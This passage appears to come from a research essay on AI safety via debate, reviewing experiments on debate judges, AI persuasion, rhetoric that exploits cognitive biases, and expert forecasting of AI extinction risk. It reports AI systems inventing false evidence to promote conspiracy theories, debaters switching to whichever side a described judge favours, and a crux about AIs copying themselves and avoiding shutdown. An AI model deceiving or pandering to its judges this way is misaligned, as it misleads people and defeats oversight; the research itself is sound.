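| Debate | Right | 47 | 62% | 70% | 1.0 |
| Debate | Wrong | 45 | 20% | 44% | 0.16 |
| Debate | Both groups | 92 | 41% | 58% | 0.028 |
| Consultancy | Right | 48 | 60% | 58% | 1.0 |
| Consultancy | Wrong | 32 | 38% | 34% | 1.0 |
| Consultancy | Both groups | 80 | 51% | 49% | 1.0 |

Debate led 19 of the 92 people from a wrong answer to the right one, and 4 the other way. The improvement was significant overall but not within either group. The people who started with a wrong general belief seemed to gain most, but they also had the most errors to correct, and after the debate they were still right less than half the time. The debate participants as a whole also started 10 points behind the consultancy participants, which gave them more room to improve.

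Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with 58 to 68 in debates. After a debate, more confident participants were somewhat more likely to be right. Excluding those who went on to deliberate with AI systems, 61% of participants who read a debate and then judged the same claim were right. Among the 28% who were at least 85% confident, 75% were right. A supervisor could therefore act on the confident verdicts and send the other questions to someone else.

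These participants had started out only moderately confident. Jones and colleagues found that, with people at that level of confidence, a single adviser could argue for truth and falsehood equally well. Debate may have helped because unsure listeners didn't have to think of the objections themselves. But the two experiments used different questions, AI systems and participants. Jones and colleagues propose trying debate on real-world factual questions like theirs, which would be a better test.

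If people learn about a subject from a debate, they should do better on other questions about it. To test this, Carro and colleagues had 89 more people read a debate on one claim and then judge a different claim about the same technology. For example, someone who read about American policy on supersonic aircraft might then judge whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. These people were right 58% of the time, compared with 51% on the original claim before the debate. Their accuracy was almost the same as that of people who judged the claim they had read about, but it was not significantly better than chance. The result is therefore only weak evidence that reading a debate on one claim helps people judge another.

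### AI judges with instructed beliefs

AI judges already had many of the relevant facts, but this did not reliably protect them from false arguments. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, chose the right answer 72% of the time before reading a debate and 48% afterwards, evidently because it couldn't rebut a stronger model's arguments. Most of the larger models kept or improved their accuracy.

Carro and colleagues studied mistaken AI judges by instructing models to hold a right or wrong general belief. Debate then raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy from 54% to 61% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50% to 60%, both significant gains. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when the instructed belief was right and fell from 13% to 8% when it was wrong. Neither change was significant, but the pattern resembles Taber and Lodge's finding that students used balanced information to support what they already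 thought.

However, the models were told to answer from an assigned point of view, which is different from believing it, and to change their minds if they met strong reasons. A model that stuck to a wrong answer may just have been following the first instruction. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, AI judges that imitated particular people and their beliefs about COVID-19 were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew whom the judges were imitating. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and AI judges without such instructions 69.8%. Instructing models to adopt human beliefs has therefore had different effects in different experiments.

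### Adding more judges

If one listener knows too little, several might know enough between them. Suppose three judges each have a probability p of being right, and their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right is

P(majority right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each judge is right 58% of the time, the majority is right 62% of the time, but if each is right only 42% of the time, the majority is right 38% of the time. Voting therefore improves accuracy after a debate has made most judges better than chance, and reduces it if they still share a misconception.

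Carro and colleagues combined their human participants' answers into 72 groups of three. The majority was right in 43% of groups before the debates and 63% afterwards, a significant improvement. Giving confident judges more weight raised the post-debate figure to 65%. The participants had not voted together, and the researchers formed the groups afterwards, partly from people whose individual results they had already reported, so this is not separate evidence that debate works.

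Other participants discussed the claim with each other after reading the debate. Their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate.

Judges on panels of identical AI models tended to conform to the majority. On panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges who were outnumbered after the debate changed their answers during the discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, those figures were 54% and 5%, and the discussion significantly lowered the panels' accuracy, from 49% to 44%.

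The evidence that outnumbered judges in such panels conform is much stronger than the evidence that false views have an advantage. These judges gave in 29% of the time when their instructed belief was right and 21% of the time when it was wrong, but the difference was not significant after the researchers took the judges' confidence into account (p = 0.22).

In panels of seven that mixed different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%, while panels of identical models did not improve. But the mixed panels also had varied instructions about their members' religion, race, gender, politics and disability, which might explain the gain instead. Panels of seven judges were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. Copies of one model are likely to share gaps in their knowledge, so adding more copies is unlikely to fill them.

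### Nobody has tested the experts

None of these experiments used specialists to judge arguments in their own field. Wood and colleagues, Taber and Lodge, and Jones and colleagues mostly studied students, and Kahan and colleagues studied the general public. Carro and colleagues deliberately recruited people who didn't know the subjects. Even the most knowledgeable participants were knowledgeable only compared with other amateurs. Someone who can list several facts about the environment is in a very different position from an ecologist who has spent years finding out which claims about it are wrong.

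An ecologist judging a debate might spot a familiar mistake immediately, or know which measurement would settle the question. Such knowledge lets the judge check an argument, and a debater can't easily explain it away. But an ecologist may also have held a mistaken view for twenty years and have an answer to every objection. Those years of study would have made the ecologist more confident and better at defending the view, without making it any truer. Disagreements among experts show that this happens to some of them.

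To learn which effect is larger, researchers could show specialists and amateurs the same debates, including some on points that most specialists get wrong. They would need to record each judge's initial answer and confidence, then ask the judge to find the faulty step in the losing argument. If specialists can find the flaw in a false argument they reject, they have used their knowledge to check it. Otherwise, they may only have been sure of the answer already.

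## Can skilled persuasion beat the truth?

Gorgias boasted that an orator could beat a doctor just by speaking better. Researchers can test this by having speakers of different skill argue for the same claims, which shows how much skill alone changes people's minds. They can also have one speaker argue for both true and false claims, which shows whether the true ones are more persuasive. AI systems make both experiments easier, because the same system can argue either side in thousands of conversations.

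### AI systems against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with increasingly skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They didn't know whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

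The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

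| Persuader | Shift in opinion, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | About 13 points |

The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. Their advantage therefore seems to have come from how much they could write in the time available.

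The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers whose firm had spent years raising money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while an AI system increased it by 21.3 pence.

Support for the same ten policy proposals rose almost three times as much when an AI system argued for them as when an ordinary person did, and the merits of the proposals can't explain that difference. But policy proposals have no ground truth, so these results can't show a falsehood beating the truth.

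### More claims, true or not

The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when Hackenburg and colleagues slowed it down. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Once the researchers controlled for the number of claims, they found no significant difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

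This could be good news, because people should change their minds when they hear relevant facts. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, found that conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories mainly by supplying relevant, well-reasoned counterevidence. But 37 claims in 14 minutes is one every 23 seconds, too fast for anyone to check. Listeners may also take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, just as students who knew little about the environment found longer messages more convincing. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points).

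Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell whether making more claims is more persuasive because each claim persuades a little, because a longer list is more likely to include something that appeals to the listener, or because length itself impresses people. They also checked whether the claims were true. The number of accurate claims explained 75% of the variation in persuasiveness, less than the total number of claims did. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and just as strongly associated with participants' sense of having learned a lot. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up. The researchers did not control how many false claims each persuader made, so these are only correlations.

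In an earlier and larger study, the methods that made AI models more persuasive also systematically made their claims less accurate. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Models told to emphasise facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models simply told to be persuasive. Training models for persuasion raised their persuasiveness by up to 51%. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point.

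A persuader who makes more claims, a larger share of them false, can both inform and mislead a listener more. Suppose an adviser makes ten claims, nine of them true. When told to be more persuasive, the adviser makes 25 claims, 18 of them true. The listener now hears twice as many true claims and seven times as many false ones.

In Khan and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but those debaters faced opponents and had verified quotations. In the political conversations, the AI's only challenger was the person it was trying to persuade, who had no easy way to check its claims.

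### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

To test whether true claims are easier to argue for, researchers need claims that are known to be true or false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI system then argued for or against the theory, with the side chosen at random, and participants rated their belief on a 100-point scale before and after. Automated fact-checking classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so when the AI argued against a theory, its position was nearly always correct.

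In three of the four experiments, the AI had permission to invent evidence. The remaining experiment required it to use only accurate arguments.

| AI system | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 23% |
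| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points | 89% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points | 82% |

Without the accuracy requirement, the truth had no consistent advantage. GPT-4o raised and lowered belief in the theories about equally, and the newer models differed in which side they argued more effectively. In the first two experiments, participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger, but across all four experiments combined, they rated the AI more favourably when it argued against the theories. All the participants were unsure at the start, so the results may not apply to people with confident views. Jones and colleagues also found no truth advantage among people who were unsure.

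The truth did better on some other measures. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. In the last experiment, participants also wrote imaginary social media posts about the theory and said whether they would share them. Arguing against a theory reduced the share who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points, while arguing for it had little effect. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about falsehoods when their reputation is at stake. Judges who had to defend their verdicts publicly might be more cautious too, but the experiment didn't test that.

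Requiring GPT-4o to be accurate reduced the effect of its arguments for conspiracy theories by about 60% and left the effect of its arguments against them almost unchanged. One reason is that, under this requirement, the model failed to argue for the theory in 15% of the conversations where it was told to, and often ended up arguing against it as it presented the facts. But even when it did argue for the theory, its arguments had only 64% of the effect they had without the requirement.

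The remaining effect came mostly from true statements. The model could select suggestive facts and leave out context, like the furnace salesman who shows a customer an accurate but incomplete chart. The accuracy requirement works like the ban on lying in Milgrom and Roberts's model, and it gave the truth an advantage even without a rival to supply the missing facts.

Someone who wants to mislead people won't tell an AI system to be accurate, so the developer or someone who checks the claims has to enforce accuracy. GPT-5.2 shows that developers can build this into a model. When told to argue for a theory and allowed to invent evidence, it usually argued against the theory instead, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points.

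Correction also worked. After hearing the case for a theory, participants read that the AI might have used false information, then talked to another AI system that rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before the study. But the researchers had told participants which side had probably misled them, and had given the second AI the first one's instructions. A debate judge has a harder task, because each side accuses the other and the judge has to work out which accusation is true.

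### Does an opponent cancel the effect of rhetoric?

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI system wrote every reply, but some participants believed their partner was human. Those who thought they were talking to AI argued back less and were more open to persuasion, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change a machine's mind. In a debate, an opponent raises objections, so the process doesn't rely on the listener to raise them.

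*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetoric still sways people when both sides speak. Each of 369 people read a debate about one of four detective stories. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Only the debaters had read the story, and neither could invent facts.

In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit one of four known weaknesses in human judgement: attachment to early information, failure to notice fallacies, deference to technical language and a preference for longer answers. They rewrote the correct side's speeches as often as the incorrect side's.

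The changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). In an otherwise even debate, that side would win about 59% of the time. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone. The experiment is evidence that such techniques work on average, but it doesn't establish which ones work.

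Liu and colleagues tested each rewritten debate on six AI judges and kept it only if at least one switched to the rewritten side and none switched away. Otherwise they generated another version. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric that had already swayed an AI judge, and ordinary rhetoric might have a smaller effect. But AI systems that learn persuasion in training go through a similar selection, so the figure may still be relevant to them.

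Being right seems to have helped less than rhetoric did. Participants chose the real culprit 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when that accuser spoke second. The researchers planned to assign equal numbers of people to each order, so about 52% were right overall, 2 points better than guessing. They had made the task difficult by choosing the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had most often suspected. The gap between 63% and 41% may be due to differences in the stories' difficulty rather than speaking order, because the right side spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two.

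A more serious limitation is that the opponent never responded to the rhetoric. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged, so the rebuttal answered the original version. A real opponent could have pointed out a fallacy or put the jargon into plain words. The experiment also had no consultancy condition, so it can't show whether hearing the other side made the rhetoric less effective. To answer that, researchers would need to show people the same rewritten case with no opponent, with an opponent who ignores the rhetoric, and with one who exposes it.

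Some evidence suggests that exposing the rhetoric would help. The 88 participants who correctly identified the side using it chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. However, the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, to avoid making people look for it, so some participants may just have called the side they rejected biased. Among the 242 people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest directing judges towards such evidence, but they haven't shown that this would improve accuracy.

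The effects of rhetoric might roughly cancel out if both sides used it equally well. But a debater with a false answer presumably has more reason to rely on it than one who can win by presenting strong evidence.

### Debaters who argue against their own answers

Irving and colleagues assumed that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Most debate experiments don't quite test this, because a debater assigned the wrong answer may have given that answer anyway. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) instead compared how well AI models defended answers they had given and answers they had rejected. They asked four models questions without an agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, and kept the 145 for which no model changed its answer when the question was reworded. The models then argued both sides of these questions, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates.

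All four models were more persuasive when defending their own answers. This fits Irving and colleagues' assumption, but GPT-5's comparisons of individual arguments don't. Without knowing which answer the model had given, GPT-5 rated arguments against that answer as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues note that lying takes people more effort and often produces more elaborate stories, though they don't know whether anything similar happens in AI systems.

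A simpler explanation is that the judge tended to agree with the debaters before they argued. It chose the same answer to a given question in 78% to 86% of its verdicts on average, whichever models were arguing. If models from different developers tend to give similar answers to moral questions, a debater defending its own answer would usually be defending the judge's answer too, and could win with the weaker argument. Since the questions have no correct answers, the experiment can't show whether true claims are easier to defend.

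Before some of the debates, the researchers told the model about a judge whose views opposed its own answer, then let it choose a side. The models often switched to the side the judge would favour, but rarely switched when they had no description of the judge. This is a problem for Roger's open consultancy because it works only if the adviser can't predict the judge's mistakes, and an adviser who knows the judge's prejudices can predict some of them.

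### Why hasn't AI persuasion changed more minds?

Some commentators reply that people worried by these experiments should look outside the laboratory. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli argues that if every political campaign and intelligence agency had access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, and that they aren't. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), Linch also concludes that AI systems probably don't yet outdo professionals outside the lab. It may be too early to tell, since American campaigns were still experimenting with AI text messages in October 2026 (CBS News, *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*).

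The best evidence for this reply is Kalla's (2026) field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, which randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points. Because chatbots can't force people into such conversations, Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy.

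Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Stafford adds in *Language models are persuasive* that anyone persuaded in one direction will probably meet persuasion in the other, especially during an election. That would act as a slow, informal debate, though the two sides might never answer each other.

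These are good reasons to expect AI to change fewer votes than the laboratory results suggest. But they concern how many people an argument reaches and how long its effect lasts. They don't show that people can tell true arguments from false ones, and Kalla's single open conversation had a large effect on the people who took part.

A debate judge is more like a laboratory participant than like a voter. Judges read the arguments to the end because that is their task, and they give a verdict within minutes, before any persuasive effect can fade. A campaign has to spend money to find voters and hold their attention, but an AI system under supervision already has its supervisor's attention.

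## Do experts argue one another towards the truth?

Most of the audiences in these experiments were amateurs who heard an argument once and decided within minutes. Criticism should work best among specialists, who can argue for months, look up whatever they doubt and object to every weak step, but it only sometimes does. Argument reliably spreads the right answer to a logic puzzle, yet it hardly changed the views of two groups of skilled forecasters who disagreed about whether AI will wipe out humanity.

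### When one person has the answer

Psychologists have often studied group reasoning with the selection task, a puzzle that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Participants see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must decide which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

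Most people pick E alone, or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Nothing behind the 4 could break it, because the rule allows consonants to have even numbers. The K doesn't matter, because the rule doesn't restrict what is behind a consonant.

In *Collaborative Reasoning*, Moshman and Geil (1998) found that 9% of students solved the task alone, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. Voting can't explain this. If each of five people has a 9% chance of being right, a majority will be right less than 1% of the time. Suppose instead that anyone who has the answer always convinces the rest. A group of n people, each with a probability p of solving the puzzle, then succeeds with probability

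P(group right) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a group of five or six, this comes to about 40%. The real groups did even better, so some of them must have found the answer together. In an interview with ProSocial World (2018), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber describe how members of a group combine what they know into a solution when each has only part of it.

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin called the basic pattern "truth wins". In 1986 he and Alan Ellis argued that it depends on demonstrability, which has four conditions. The group must share a system for judging answers, such as logic or arithmetic, and must have enough information to reach the answer with it. Members who are wrong must know enough to recognise the right answer when they hear it. The member who is right must have the ability, time and motivation to explain it. On questions of taste or judgement, a group tends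 to adopt a view only when most of its members already hold it.

The condition about motivation can easily fail outside a laboratory. In *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively*, Niccum (2022) quotes the management researcher Nate Meikle, who points out that an employee may care more about pleasing the boss than about getting the right answer.

In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) tested whether groups accept the right answer to a puzzle because the person who found it is the most confident member. In two experiments, they gave people working alone an argument against the answer they had chosen, with no sign of how confident its author was. Many people switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and hardly anyone switched the other way. In two further experiments,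 people solved puzzles alone and then in groups. The member with the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even when someone else was more confident. Many of the people who had been convinced could then solve new puzzles alone, so they had understood the argument.

A puzzle that Mercier credits to this study shows how short such an argument can be. Peter, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Henry, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, though it is tempting to say that nobody can tell, because Linda might or might not be married. If she is married, she is looking at Henry, and if she isn't, Peter is looking at her. A listener can check this argument in seconds without trusting the speaker.

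Hearing the argument for a right answer persuades people much more than just seeing the answer. *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, by Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, reports an experiment with large groups in which a counterintuitive right answer spread when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show one another their answers.

Mercier and Sperber explain these results with the argumentative theory of reasoning, which holds that reasoning mainly serves to convince other people and to evaluate their arguments. People are biased and lazy when they produce arguments, because they look for reasons to support what they already think. They are more demanding when they evaluate someone else's. Mercier concludes that reasoning improves when opinions conflict, because people then put more of their effort into evaluation. Debate divides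 the work in a similar way, since biased debaters produce the arguments and the judge only evaluates them.

In *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked people to estimate how well individuals and groups would do on the selection task. Every sample underestimated how much group discussion improves performance, even the sample of psychologists who study reasoning.

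But nobody in these groups was trying to win by arguing for the wrong cards. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*, discussion helps when people disagree but have a common incentive. AI debaters competing for a reward don't have one. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, GPT-4.5 talked most of the unsure students into false answers, even though some of the questions were about probability and logic. Those students had nobody with them who knew the proof. A provable answer protects an audience only if someone presents the proof and the audience can follow it.

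### Four months of argument about extinction

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to try to get experts to agree on questions that nobody can settle with a proof. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) describes how 80 experts, 32 of them in AI, and 89 "superforecasters" estimated the chances of disasters from AI, nuclear war, disease and other causes. The superforecasters had predicted short-term political and economic events unusually well in earlier tournaments.

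The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. In the third stage, the organisers combined these teams so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other. In the fourth, each team read the forecasts of other teams. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage, and they wrote more than five million words explaining them.

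The organisers gave cash prizes to the participants whose comments and explanations were voted most useful by their teammates. They couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they also paid participants for predicting what the other participants would forecast.

At the start, the median AI expert gave a 6% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.5%. By the end, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The gap had narrowed from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. The superforecasters had also moved slightly away from the experts' original view. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, who led the study, said that the experts might have responded to the news rather than to the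 arguments, and that he considered persuasion "largely a wash".

Some of the exchanges Karger read made no progress. An expert would cite the risk estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* also blamed the format. They had argued in comment threads with mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts' final figure could be lower partly because of who stayed.

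Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, thought the tournament spread its arguments over too many questions. In an account quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, he says he would have preferred to concentrate on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might pass human ability. He also noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise in his part of the tournament.

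The economist Robert Aumann proved that people cannot go on disagreeing if they reason perfectly, start from the same prior beliefs, and have common knowledge of one another's current beliefs. His theorem makes the lack of agreement look irrational, but *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice.

Without that assumption, two groups can share all their evidence and stay just as far apart. Suppose one group puts the chance of extinction at 6% and the other at 0.5%, and both accept that a piece of news halves the odds. The first group should drop to about 3.1% and the second to about 0.25%. Both have responded correctly, and the first group's estimate is still about twelve times the second's. To close the gap, one side would have to persuade the other that its starting point was wrong.

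In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the organisers, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), favour the less flattering explanation that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views. They suggest that participants did so more freely on questions where they faced little risk of embarrassment. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were. Both findings fit this explanation, but they don't rule out that these participants sincerely believed the danger was decades away.

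### Checking the forecasts that came due

By 2025, the organisers knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. Individual members of both groups did worse than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

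The experts did better on AI. Both groups underestimated how fast it would improve, but the experts gave the actual outcomes on four AI benchmarks an average probability of 25%, and the superforecasters gave them 10%. One benchmark was QuALITY, the reading test that many debate experiments use. Another was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. The experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%.

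The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the experts by more. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but they were right only about AI.

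The correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk was close to zero, so we can't use these results to decide which group to believe about extinction. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts did improve accuracy, though, without requiring anyone to change their mind. The median was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, a much larger difference than any between the groups.

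### Asking what would change each side's mind

People who can't settle a dispute by arguing may be able to agree on a test. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues call this "adversarial collaboration", in which opposing scientists jointly design research that could decide between their views. For example, *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) describes two studies of 6,181 Americans that tested rival hypotheses about whether political ideology affects how people respond to evidence.

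Josh Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried the same approach on AI risk in April and May 2023. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, they recruited 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

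| Study | Group | Risk from AI by 2100, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| Collaboration, 2023 | Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Collaboration, 2023 | Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The tournament question in the table was about extinction, while the collaboration's was about a broader "existential catastrophe". Many participants in the collaboration who changed their forecasts didn't attribute the change to the arguments they had heard.

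Misunderstanding seems to explain little of this, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. However, one commenter on the results noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first point, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.

The main task was to find cruxes, questions with answers due by 2030 that would change people's estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Sceptics said this would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance. The concerned group would worry less if years of progress passed without such a finding.

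Even one of the best cruxes would close on average only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. The researchers had hoped for more, but point out that a large disagreement is unlikely to depend on any single question. If it did, the two sides would probably already disagree less.

The groups agreed on more than one would expect from their headline numbers. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance to a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans by 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

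The two groups also differed about what makes an argument convincing. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theories with many steps. The concerned group gave such theories more weight, and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Neither side could refute the other by pointing to a mistake, because they disagreed about the right starting point.

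### A stalemate doesn't identify the loser

One commenter on the collaboration thought its outcome counted against the concerned group, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had failed to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records. The commenter added that people who work on AI safety have more to lose by changing their minds, since their work matters enormously if they are right.

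This is some evidence, but the sceptics' arguments had also failed to move most of the concerned group very far. The sceptics' good records came mainly from short-term questions about politics and economics, and superforecasters later did worse than experts at predicting AI benchmark results. Another commenter had already suggested that the concerned group relied on long arguments because anyone who predicts a break with the past has more to explain than someone who predicts more of the same. The critic accepted this, but replied that it doesn't make long arguments any more likely to be right.

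Waiting won't settle the matter either, as the Astral Codex Ten post points out. If humanity survives to 2100, someone who gave AI a 3% chance of causing extinction will have expected that outcome almost as strongly as someone who gave it 0.38%. The ratio of the two probabilities of survival is

0.97 / 0.9962 ≈ 0.974

If AI causes extinction, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. If it doesn't, an observer who had thought the two equally credible should still give the 3% forecast a 49.3% chance of being the better one. To favour the lower forecast by 20 to 1, the observer would need to see more than 110 worlds like ours survive.

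The estimates themselves may also be unreliable. The institute asked members of the public the same questions, and their median estimate of extinction from AI was 2%, between the experts' and the superforecasters'. When the researchers gave them examples of rare events with known probabilities, the median fell to one in 30 million. Some people seem to have picked the lowest figure offered. When Karger described this test, nobody had repeated it with the experts or superforecasters, so part of their disagreement could come from how they turn "very unlikely" into a number.

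Agreement would not have shown that the forecasters were right, just as panels of identical AI judges often agreed because outnumbered members gave in.

### Agreement before anyone has checked everything

Mathematicians accepted the classification of finite simple groups, one of their most important theorems, about two decades before its proof was complete. A group is a mathematical structure that can describe symmetries, such as the ways of rotating a cube so that it looks the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are of whole numbers. According to the theorem, every finite simple group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions.

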